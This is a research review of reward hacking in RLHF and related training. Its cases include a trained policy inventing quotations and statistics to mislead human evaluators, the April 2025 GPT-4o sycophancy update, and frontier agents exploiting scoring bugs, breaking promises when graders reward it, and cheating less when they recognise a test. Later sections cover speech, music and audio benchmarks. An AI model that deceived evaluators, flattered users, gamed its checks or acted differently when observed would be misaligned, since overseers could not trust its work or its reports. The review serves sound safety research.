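The trained reading policy invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. The model had also invented evidence before training, but its arguments were often inconsistent. In one case it defended one answer at the start and the other by the end. The trained programming policy wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness is unlikely to explain their errors.

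Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the misleading behaviour came from the imperfect rewards and not from PPO itself.

### What the reward model could not see

Researchers who had planned to build on the study later re-ran its code and found that their trained reading policies gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

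The code had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that the vast majority did not. During PPO, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so persuasiveness was almost the only thing left to reward. The paper presents the set-up as standard practice and mentions neither restriction.

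The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They used a model that could process longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. This time accuracy rose substantially along with the reward.

In another run, they kept the new model and the reasoning but restored the missing-information problem. Accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it did not fall during training, whereas it had fallen when they re-ran the original code. This suggests that the older model, the lack of step-by-step reasoning or some smaller difference also contributed to the original failure, which the critics attribute entirely to the missing information.

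The critics corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat any of the human evaluations. In the programming task, a 384-token limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The critics thought this could have contributed to the result but would be somewhat surprised if the cutoff explained most of it.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues argued that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document. They maintained that the deception was unintended but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

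The reply makes the set-up easier to defend as an example of what can go wrong, but not as standard RLHF. The human evaluators had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers after model training remains valid. But the reading task most likely shows that a policy learns to sound right when its judge cannot check the facts. This failure comes from the limits of what the reward can measure, and it could happen even if every human label were accurate. The programming result is more convincing, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preference. The study also gives little evidence on whether weaker optimisation would have misled fewer people.

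### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

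Before release, the update's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

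The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that the update had started to reward. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, this would have appeared as an improvement in the test results.

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

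### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI established that the updated model was more sycophantic and that its tests had missed this, but it was less certain of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback, which can sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

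In an earlier statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI was less cautious and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But in these accounts, OpenAI does not report how often users gave a thumbs-up to answers that wrongly agreed with them, or what happened when it trained the same update without the new signal.

The suspicion about thumbs-up data is reasonable. The person who clicks the button usually also wrote the prompt, which is the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect labels to be most sycophantic. Still, biased clicks alone would not determine the outcome. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the primary reward by 0.1 points and raises the thumbs-up reward by 0.3, and that the second reward has weight $w$. The pull towards agreement is then

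$$\eta\,(-0.1 + 0.3\,w)$$

which is negative when $w$ is below one third and positive when it is above. A developer could therefore turn a model sycophantic by changing the weight, with the same users clicking in the same way and the same optimisation strength $\eta$.

The episode is more realistic than any of the laboratory experiments, since it involved a commercial model and ordinary users, but it is also much harder to interpret. The update changed the feedback data, the mix of rewards and other parts of training at the same time, and the rollback reversed them all at once, so the episode can show that something in the update was at fault, but not which part. OpenAI says that it often tests such adjustments separately before combining them, and that each of these had looked beneficial on its own. But the release process had no sycophancy evaluation, so those separate tests may have revealed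 little about the cause.

User reports are weaker evidence still. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 9.1% of them as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking, but nobody verified the incidents. The published reports come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, so programmers are probably overrepresented, and users who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it. The collection cannot show how common either problem is or how the models were trained.

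### Frontier models in late 2026

Most recent research on reward hacking in the strongest models concerns training other than RLHF, in which the model does tasks such as programming and earns reward for passing a check. Human preference plays little or no part in that reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, described models getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, although the same models disavowed such strategies when asked.

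Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have since studied reward-seeking as a possible cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they define it as adapting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

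To measure reward-seeking, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain coding style $f$ and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies used the style:

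$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{leadership prefers } f)$$

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader more than with the leadership. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For one coding style, this version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

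They then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. The model's honesty also came to depend more on the reward it expected. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether it broke the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

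Because the checkpoints come from a single run, this comparison isolates the effect of further training much better than the GPT-4o episode does. But it covers only one run, and the mix of tasks may have changed during training. The model also had not finished training, so the comparison doesn't show how the released o3 behaved.

Newer models seem to cheat less often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The rate for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2%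 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Low rates of cheating on a test may not carry over to other conditions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on teams of agents built on six frontier models and told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated too.

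A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment using a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

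## Listening tests of speech and music generators

Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell when people approved a wrong answer. There is no answer key for whether a voice sounds natural or a melody is pleasant, so listeners' ratings are the best available estimate of true quality. Several teams have collected these ratings before and after reward training. Only two of the teams below trained on people's choices between clips, while the others used automatic metrics, emotion labels, expert recordings or predicted ratings.

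### Clearer words in a flatter voice

Shin and colleagues wanted a natural Korean voice for call centres. They trained a speech generator on about 36,000 hours of Korean, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers. The GRPO run that made this voice monotone used an automatic metric from a speech recogniser as its reward:

$$R = \left(\frac{0.6}{U_c} + \frac{0.4}{U_\ell}\right)^{-1}, \qquad U_c = 1 - \tanh(\tau_c\, c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}$$

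Here $c$ is the character error rate (CER), and $\ell$ measures how improbable the words are given the audio, according to the recogniser, averaged over tokens. The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each score falls. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so a low score on either part lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary weighted average. A clip with no errors but a likelihood score of 0.5 scores 0.71, compared with 0.80 under an ordinary weighted average.

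Training removed about seven wrong characters per thousand. Twenty-seven people listened to pairs of clips and cast 596 votes for the clip with more natural pitch and flow. In Elo ratings calculated from those votes, the voice fell by almost 400 points, which means listeners should choose the original voice about nine times out of ten.

No term in the reward measures pitch, so the policy could flatten it without penalty. The likelihood term $\ell$ may also have encouraged flat delivery. At a CER of 2.9%, many of the clips in a GRPO group probably contained no errors, so the differences in their rewards came from $\ell$. If the recogniser assigns the highest likelihood to level, typical speech, GRPO would favour such speech even among clips that were already intelligible. Shin and colleagues did not test the two terms separately.

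They then added speaker similarity, another automatic metric, with a weight of 0.2, and many utterances failed to end. Under the reward formula, these failures probably did not raise the total reward. If the other scores are perfect, raising the cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the total reward from 0.95 to 0.98. With $\tau_c = 1$, a CER of 43% would lower it to about 0.74. The paper does not give $\tau_c$, but unless it was very small, the failures probably came from unstable training, not hacking. Listeners still rated this voice 879, above the monotone one.

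Callers may care about more than naturalness. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that a voice's rating for human-likeness can differ from how much listeners prefer it in conversation. The votes Shin and colleagues collected show that the trained voice sounded less natural, but they don't quite show that customers would be worse served.

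### Was the reward or the optimiser at fault?

Shin and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the reward and not the optimiser, based on their DPO training with human preferences. In each of three rounds, they used newly generated clips and 200 new choices, with the previous round's model as the reference.

| Model | Source of the reward | CER | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 2.90% | 1150 |
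| GRPO | Automatic metric | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | Automatic metric | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | Human preferences | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | Human preferences | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | Human preferences | 3.30% | 1064 |

The round 1 rating was 54 points below the starting model's, although the paper describes it as rising. Only the round 2 model beat the starting model, and the round 3 model was 86 points below it. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With nine rated systems, each was in about 130 votes, so each rating probably has a standard error of around 30 points. The round 2 gain could easily be chance and the round 3 loss is borderline significant, but the drop under GRPO is far too large to be noise.

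Shin and colleagues also write that DPO restores the variation in pitch. But they started DPO from the same model as GRPO, before any flattening, so no variation had been lost. A more cautious reading is that DPO training on 600 human choices left the voice about as natural as it was before.

That could be because human preferences are a better reward, or because training on so few pairs barely changed the model. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser, someone would have to run DPO on pairs ranked by the recogniser, or GRPO on a reward model fitted to listeners' choices.

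Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, came closer by keeping GRPO and changing only the reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model voices characters from Chinese television dramas, given a description of the scene and the character. The reward combined CER with a style score, neither of which includes human judgement of quality. To compute the style score, an audio-language model takes the generated clip as input and predicts the real actor's recording of the same line. The score is the average log-probability of the recording's tokens, on the assumption that a clip in the right style makes the recording easier to predict.

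The combined reward was zero if the CER exceeded 20%. Otherwise, it was the style score plus 15, minus ten times the CER. Forty-eight annotators then rated the voices from 0.5 to 5 on how well they fit the character and scene.

| Reward used in GRPO | CER | Style score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| CER only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Style only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
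| Both | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

When CER was the only reward, the speech became flatter and less expressive, as in the Korean experiment. When style was the only reward, the policy learned to add fixed, repetitive sounds to the end of its utterances. These sounds produced the highest style score of all but made the speech largely unintelligible. The confidence intervals are only about ±0.05, so the differences in rating are not in doubt.

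The style-only result also shows that a score's good correlation with listeners' judgements does not guarantee that training on it will improve the output. Before training, Ren and colleagues had compared the style score with the judgements of 32 expert listeners. When two clips differed by more than 0.1, listeners preferred the higher-scoring clip over 80% of the time. The style-only policy scored 0.135 higher than the fine-tuned model on average, so that check would have predicted a clear improvement, but listeners rated it two points lower.

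These runs partly support Shin and colleagues' conclusion. The same algorithm improved the voice with one reward and damaged it with two others, so GRPO doesn't flatten speech by itself. *EmphTTS* likewise keeps GRPO and adds a reward for emphasis to preserve variation in pitch. But every run by Ren and colleagues lasted 1,000 iterations with a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). A shorter run on CER alone might have removed the worst errors and left the expression intact, so optimisation strength could also have contributed to the damage.

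### Gradients through an emotion classifier

GRPO learns only from a score for each clip. Differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), the method of Gao, Du and Zhang, gives the policy much more information. It replaces each hard choice of speech token with a weighted blend of tokens, so the reward changes smoothly with the policy's parameters $\theta$. The chain rule then gives the exact direction in which to change them:

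$$\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\tau$ is the generated sequence. The policy learns how altering each token would raise the reward. An attacker uses the same information to build an adversarial example, an input with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

In the RRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues applied DiffRO to emotional speech, using a classifier's recognition of the requested emotion as the reward. They report that the policy raised this reward by producing mouth clicks and harsh plosives (consonants such as p and t). Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on five-point scales.

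| System | Expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, the original generator | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional speech | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Compared with the fine-tuned model, DiffRO raised expressiveness from 3.52 to 3.65 and lowered naturalness from 3.72 to 3.61. Wang and colleagues call the drop in naturalness substantial, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both scales. Overlap does not rule out a real difference. If the ratings are treated as independent, the gain in expressiveness is about two standard errors and the loss of naturalness about one and a half. The same people rated every system, so a paired analysis might have shown whether these differences are real, but the paper does not report one.

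The ratings alone are therefore weak evidence of hacking. Listeners found DiffRO's speech more expressive than the original generator's and about as natural, so the reward produced some of what the researchers wanted. The unrequested clicks are stronger evidence because they don't belong in angry or happy speech. The paper doesn't count them, so it is hard to know how often the policy used them.

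### Making the classifier harder to fool

RRPO trains the policy the same way DiffRO does but changes the classifier. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful, and made three changes to discourage shortcuts.

They started with label smoothing, which makes the classifier less confident. The target for an angry clip becomes 92% angry instead of 100%, with 2% for each of the other emotions. Because the reward is the negative of the classifier's loss, a clip rated 99% angry gets a lower reward than one rated 92%, so the policy gains nothing by exaggerating the classifier's cues past that point.

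The next change overlays a stretch of one clip, at a random volume, on another clip. The target becomes a blend of the two labels, weighted by how long and how loud the added stretch is. The classifier thus learns to change its output in proportion to how much of the sound has changed. This is probably the most direct defence against clicks, since a very short noise should no longer change the output much.

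Finally, adversarial training shifts the classifier's high-level features for each clip, rather than the waveform, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. It then trains the classifier to label the clip correctly despite the shift.

With the new classifier as the reward, the policy scored highest on both scales. Its naturalness score was 0.20 points above DiffRO's, about two and a half standard errors, so the evidence that the new classifier helped is stronger than the evidence of the damage it was meant to repair. The policy also became slightly more expressive, which suggests that clicks had not been the only way to raise the reward.

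It is less clear which change produced the gain. Wang and colleagues added the changes one at a time but tested only the classifier's accuracy on other emotion datasets. They did not train separate policies or run listening tests for each change. On one Mandarin dataset, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.8% with label smoothing and to 82.3% with mixing, then fell to 81.7% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on an English dataset but raised it on a second Mandarin one. Higher accuracy on real recordings is only indirect evidence that a classifier will resist artefacts that no real speaker produces. The paper is also unclear about whether the original classifier had the same further training on the 10,000 recordings, which could explain part of the gain.

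Training on random perturbations may be a simpler substitute for adversarial training. Alavi and Williamson found that it protected a speech-quality predictor about as well as training on perturbations from a learned attacker, but they did not test emotion classifiers.

### Pauses for older listeners

Han and colleagues trained a slow Cantonese voice using a reward that combined an automatic pronunciation check with a reward model fitted to recordings of healthcare professionals. The professionals read each text twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once like a newsreader.

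Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model's clips averaged 19.6 seconds with 5.4 seconds of silence, almost exactly matching the professionals' pace. GRPO then added eight seconds, most of it silence. Syllable errors also rose from 9.9% to 11.6%, even though pronunciation made up half of the reward.

The reward model's scores help explain the overshoot. In one example, it scored the professional's recording 2.67 and two generated versions 3.50 and 3.67. The larger gap, 1.00 point, corresponds to a prediction that the generated speech would win 73% of comparisons with the real speech. The model's training pairs ranked the professionals' delivery above a newsreader's, but they included no clip that was worse for being too slow. If the model had learned to score pauses highly, it had no examples showing when pausing became excessive.

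Han and colleagues mapped each of the two scores to a range from 0 to 1 before combining them. The real recording then scores 0.94 and the generated ones 0.97 and 0.98. The extra pauses raised the score very little, but GRPO can amplify even a small advantage when the clips in a group otherwise score alike.

To address this, they trained the reward model on the policy's own output. After each of five rounds of training, they gave the policy's intelligible clips a target between those for the newsreader style and the professionals' recordings, then retrained the reward model. In a further stage, they did something similar with 5,000 new sentences that had no professional recordings, setting the targets from the reward model's ranking of clips with similar pronunciation.

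The retrained reward model scored the two generated versions below the real one. After the five rounds, clips averaged 20.6 seconds and the rating recovered from 2.70 to 3.54, close to its level before reinforcement learning (3.55). The further stage raised it to 3.78, a significant improvement over the starting model, though the test had only eight listeners.

The listeners gave the professionals' own recordings 3.45, a lower score than they gave the best synthetic voice, which had learned to imitate that speech. Resemblance to the professionals was therefore an imperfect proxy for what these listeners liked, which would limit the reward model even if it measured resemblance perfectly.

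### Music that users chose

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) collected the largest set of human preferences in any of these studies. The researchers put Google's MusicLM, which generates music from a text description, on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and users could award a trophy to the one they liked better, with no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 300,000 pairs.

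The reward model predicted only 60% of users' choices on new pairs. Musical taste may vary too much between people for a model to do much better, since members of the research team also agreed with the users 60% of the time on a sample of 156 pairs. For comparison, Cideron and colleagues cite agreement of 73–77% for text summaries.

Two of the rewards did not come from users. An automatic metric compared the music with the text prompt, and a quality predictor, trained on ratings from paid listeners, estimated how professional the recording sounded. Experienced listeners then compared the resulting models on 101 prompts, considering fit to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal.

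| Reward | Source | Wins against MusicLM, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Text match and sound quality | Automatic metric and human ratings | 83% |
| User preferences | Human preferences | 74% |
| Text match and quality, then user preferences | All three | 87% |

These improvements are large, and the versions that listeners heard showed no sign of hacking. But the researchers had chosen those versions partly by listening to the music themselves, and the ones trained on user preferences had only 1,000 or 2,000 steps of that training. The researchers believed that overoptimisation of this reward began before 2,000 steps, whereas the other rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Nobody collected ratings for the later versions, so the study can't show when, or how far, listeners' approval would have fallen.

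Training on user preferences lowered the automatic text-match score slightly at first, from 0.58 to 0.55, and drastically when it continued for too long. The score fell because users' choices depended little on the prompt. They picked the clip that better matched it only 51.6% of the time, and removing the prompt from the reward model's input hardly changed its accuracy. The preference data showed which clips users enjoyed but gave the reward model little training signal about whether a clip matched its prompt.

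Optimising sound quality alone kept raising the predicted quality, but after 10,000 steps the music began to score lower on the user-preference model. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for general audio with purely automatic rewards. When the researchers rewarded only the match between text and sound, the match score rose from 0.546 to 0.565, but the distance between generated and real audio grew from 162 to 172. They ran no listening test, so it is unclear whether anyone would have heard the difference.

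### The same two chords

A musician who improvises with a model may notice a problem that a listener would miss in a single clip. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to add chords to a melody as someone plays it, without knowing which note comes next. The reward was calculated without human ratings of the music, using models that had learned to recognise which chords belong with which melody, plus penalties for faults such as long silences.

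Reinforcement learning made the chords fit the melody better but vary less. The researchers measured fit by the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord, and variety by a score that estimates the number of distinct patterns.

| Model | Fit | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 29.5 |
| After, with the coherence reward and penalties | 0.48 | 20.8 |
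| After, with the adversarial reward added | 0.50 | 26.6 |
| Human-composed chords | 0.73 | 27.9 |

Chord variety can be too high as well as too low. On a collection of songs it had never seen, the model scored 16.4 for variety before reinforcement learning, while the real chords scored only 11.0. Some of the model's variety must have come from wrong chords, so part of the later fall was an improvement. After training on the coherence reward, however, the model scored 8.0, below the real chords.

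The reward included a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row. One musician who played with an earlier system, trained with the same kinds of reward and penalty, complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords would avoid the penalty.

Wu and colleagues address this by adding a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from human-composed ones. The policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is human-composed. A sequence that alternates endlessly between two chords is easy to recognise as artificial, so it gets little extra reward. The discriminator doesn't receive the melody as input, so the original reward is still needed to measure whether the chords fit it.

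A discriminator that learns too fast would reject everything and leave the policy with no useful signal to learn from. The researchers therefore updated it once for every five policy updates at the start, and later only when the policy's average extra reward exceeded 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 63%.

Across three training runs, variety averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. Switching from PPO to a version of GRPO produced the same loss of variety and the same recovery, so the problem was not specific to PPO. Wu and colleagues also conclude that a KL penalty is insufficient, but they gave it a weight of only 0.001, and a stronger penalty might have worked better. When they removed only the rule-based penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards despite the discriminator, using sequences that broke the format for writing chords.

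Twelve experienced musicians compared the new system with the earlier one and with the model before reinforcement learning. They rated the new system significantly higher than the earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. However, the earlier system had also learned from fewer songs and lacked a term that encourages random variation. The musicians never played with the version that differed only in the discriminator, so their ratings are weaker evidence for the discriminator's benefit than the measurements are.

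### A piano model and a predictor of enjoyment

*SMART* used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a small model that writes piano music as notes, which a synthesiser then plays. The reward was the "content enjoyment" score from Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a model trained on human ratings of ten-second clips. Fourteen people rated the music 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale after 200 rounds of training. The new pieces had more notes, fewer gaps and more variation in loudness, which may be why people enjoyed them more.

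The predictor's scores overstate the quality of the generated music. It often scored this music higher than real performances, including a Chopin waltz played by Ashkenazy (7.60) and a live recording by the jazz pianist Oscar Peterson (7.48). The researchers take this as a sign of the predictor's limits.

The 14 listeners did not hear the less varied pieces from the longer run, which had 1,000 rounds and no KL penalty. Even if they had, their test might not have revealed the lack of variety, because someone who rates one ten-second clip at a time could enjoy every clip from a model that always writes nearly the same piece. The reward also scores each clip alone, so it does not measure variety either.

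### How these hacks compare with those in text

The table gives the source of each reward and the nearest failure in text models. Some of the matches are loose.

| Study | Source of the reward | Effect of optimisation | Nearest failure in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, GRPO | Automatic metric | Monotone speech | None close |
| Ren and colleagues, style only | Automatic metric | Repeated sounds at the end | Padding |
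| Wang and colleagues, DiffRO | Human emotion labels | Clicks and harsh consonants | Meaningless high-scoring strings |
| Han and colleagues | Expert recordings and an automatic metric | Long pauses | Padding |
| Cideron and colleagues, user preferences | Human preferences | Poorer match to the prompt, late in training | Pleasing the user at the request's expense |
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic metric | A few repeated chords | Repetitive answers |
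| *SMART*, longest run | Predictor trained on human ratings | Pieces that sound alike | Repetitive answers |

Padding carries over most directly from text to audio. Pauses can lengthen speech without adding information, just as caveats can lengthen a written answer. The cause can differ, though, because text reward models often learn to favor length from people's choices between answers. In the Cantonese case, the reward model learned from demonstrations that were slow for a good reason, without anyone choosing the slower clips.

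Flattery has no close match here, because a speech generator that reads out a given text has no opinions to adjust. The nearest case is the music that followed its prompt less closely. The users who awarded the trophies had written the prompts themselves or picked them from suggestions, so they were judging responses to their own requests, much like people who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, and they favored music they enjoyed over music that matched the prompt.

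The monotone voice is possible because a reward computed from a transcript is based on only part of what the listener hears, however accurate the recogniser is. Text models don't have this problem because their reward model receives every word the reader will see, even if it judges them badly.

Clicks depend on the waveform itself. Like the meaningless strings that fool text reward models, they are not something a person would produce as an example of quality. But a policy that starts from fluent text would have to abandon language to reach such a string, while a click can be very short and leave the words intact. This probably makes artefacts much easier for a speech policy to find, especially when it has the classifier's gradients. Reward models also differ in how easily they are fooled. Alavi and Williamson's attacks, which made small changes to the audio, fooled the popular quality predictors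 NISQA on 90% of clips and UTMOS on only 6%.

A policy that writes notes cannot add clicks to the audio, because the synthesiser's sounds are fixed. In *SMART*, changing the synthesiser's recorded instrument sounds raised the predicted enjoyment of the same music from 5.3 to as much as 6.6. The policy could not exploit this large weakness in the predictor.

In these studies, listeners' ratings fell sharply only after training on rewards that contained no human judgement of quality. Rewards based on preferences or predicted ratings mostly improved listeners' ratings or changed them little. But the preference-based DPO used only a few hundred pairs, Cideron and colleagues selected early versions of their models, partly by ear, and no one rated the output of *SMART*'s longest run. None of these studies had listeners rate the output of a speech or music generator that was optimised hard against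 human preferences.

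## Tests of whether audio models listen before they answer

When questions about a recording have an answer key, researchers can score an audio-language model's answers without human listeners. But a model can match the key without using the recording. *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question that asks which event goes with clickety-clack sounds. The options are a train on tracks, footsteps on a wooden floor, a machine in a factory and a horse on a road. Many people would pick the train without hearing anything, and a model rewarded for correct answers would get the same reward for doing so as for listening.

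Nearly all the studies below used verifiable rewards, which check an answer against a key and involve no human preferences. Their results are therefore more relevant to shortcuts in question datasets than to human feedback. The clear exception is Step-Audio-R1.5, whose developers added RLHF because they thought answer-only rewards had made its predecessor worse at conversation.

### Taking the sound away

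The simplest test keeps the question and its options, swaps the recording for silence or removes it, and compares the model's accuracy with random guessing. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, use this test to define audio-contribution. For a question $q$ with recording $a$ and correct answer $y$,

$$\mathrm{AC} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(a,q) = y] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(\mathbf{0},q) = y]$$

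where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $\mathbf{0}$ is 30 seconds of silence. The value is 1 if the model is right only with the recording, −1 if it is right only with silence, and 0 otherwise. The paper treats a zero as a sign that the model gave the same answer both times, though two different wrong answers would also produce it.

One test ran five open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with silence in place of the audio. MMAU covers sound, music and speech; MMAR has harder questions about the same kinds of audio; and MMSU covers spoken language.

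| Benchmark | Random guessing | Average with silence | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (1,000-question version) | 25.5% | 49.8% | 38.8–58.4% |
| MMAR | 29.3% | 36.6% | 32.4–46.5% |
| MMSU | 25.0% | 37.8% | 34.1–42.7% |

If a model knows the answers to some questions from the text and guesses on the rest, these averages imply that the text is enough to answer about 33% of the questions in MMAU, 17% in MMSU and 10% in MMAR. The MMAR figure may be slightly too high, because the paper gives the top model's score as both 46.5% and 40.5%, and only the lower number fits that model's scores by category.

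A high score when silence replaces the recording shows that the text is often enough to answer the questions, but the model may still use the recording when it has one. A sensible listener would also use the wording to narrow the options. The change in this score when the model is trained is more informative.

### Sorting the training questions

He et al. also built a training set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote them, mostly from captions of recordings, and was instructed to make them impossible to answer without hearing the audio. The instructions did not work well. When the researchers ran three audio models on the whole set with silence in place of the recordings, at least two of the three answered correctly on 54.8% of the questions, compared with about 16% expected from independent guessing. The share ranged from 27% for questions about the timing of events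 to 75% for questions drawn from a dataset designed to test reasoning about audio.

The researchers labeled these questions weak in audio contribution and the remaining 45.2% strong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, on correct answers and trained it further with GRPO.

| Questions for fine-tuning | Questions for GRPO | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 74.2% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
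| Mixed | Strong only | 76.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Weak only | Strong only | 78.2% | 65.3% | 69.3% |

The first two rows share a fine-tuned model, so they give the cleanest comparison. Restricting GRPO to questions that needed the audio raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points on every benchmark. The gain on MMSU is the most reliable because that benchmark has 5,000 questions, while the other two have 1,000 each. GRPO on mixed questions added little, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on the parts of MMAR and MMSU that need the audio.

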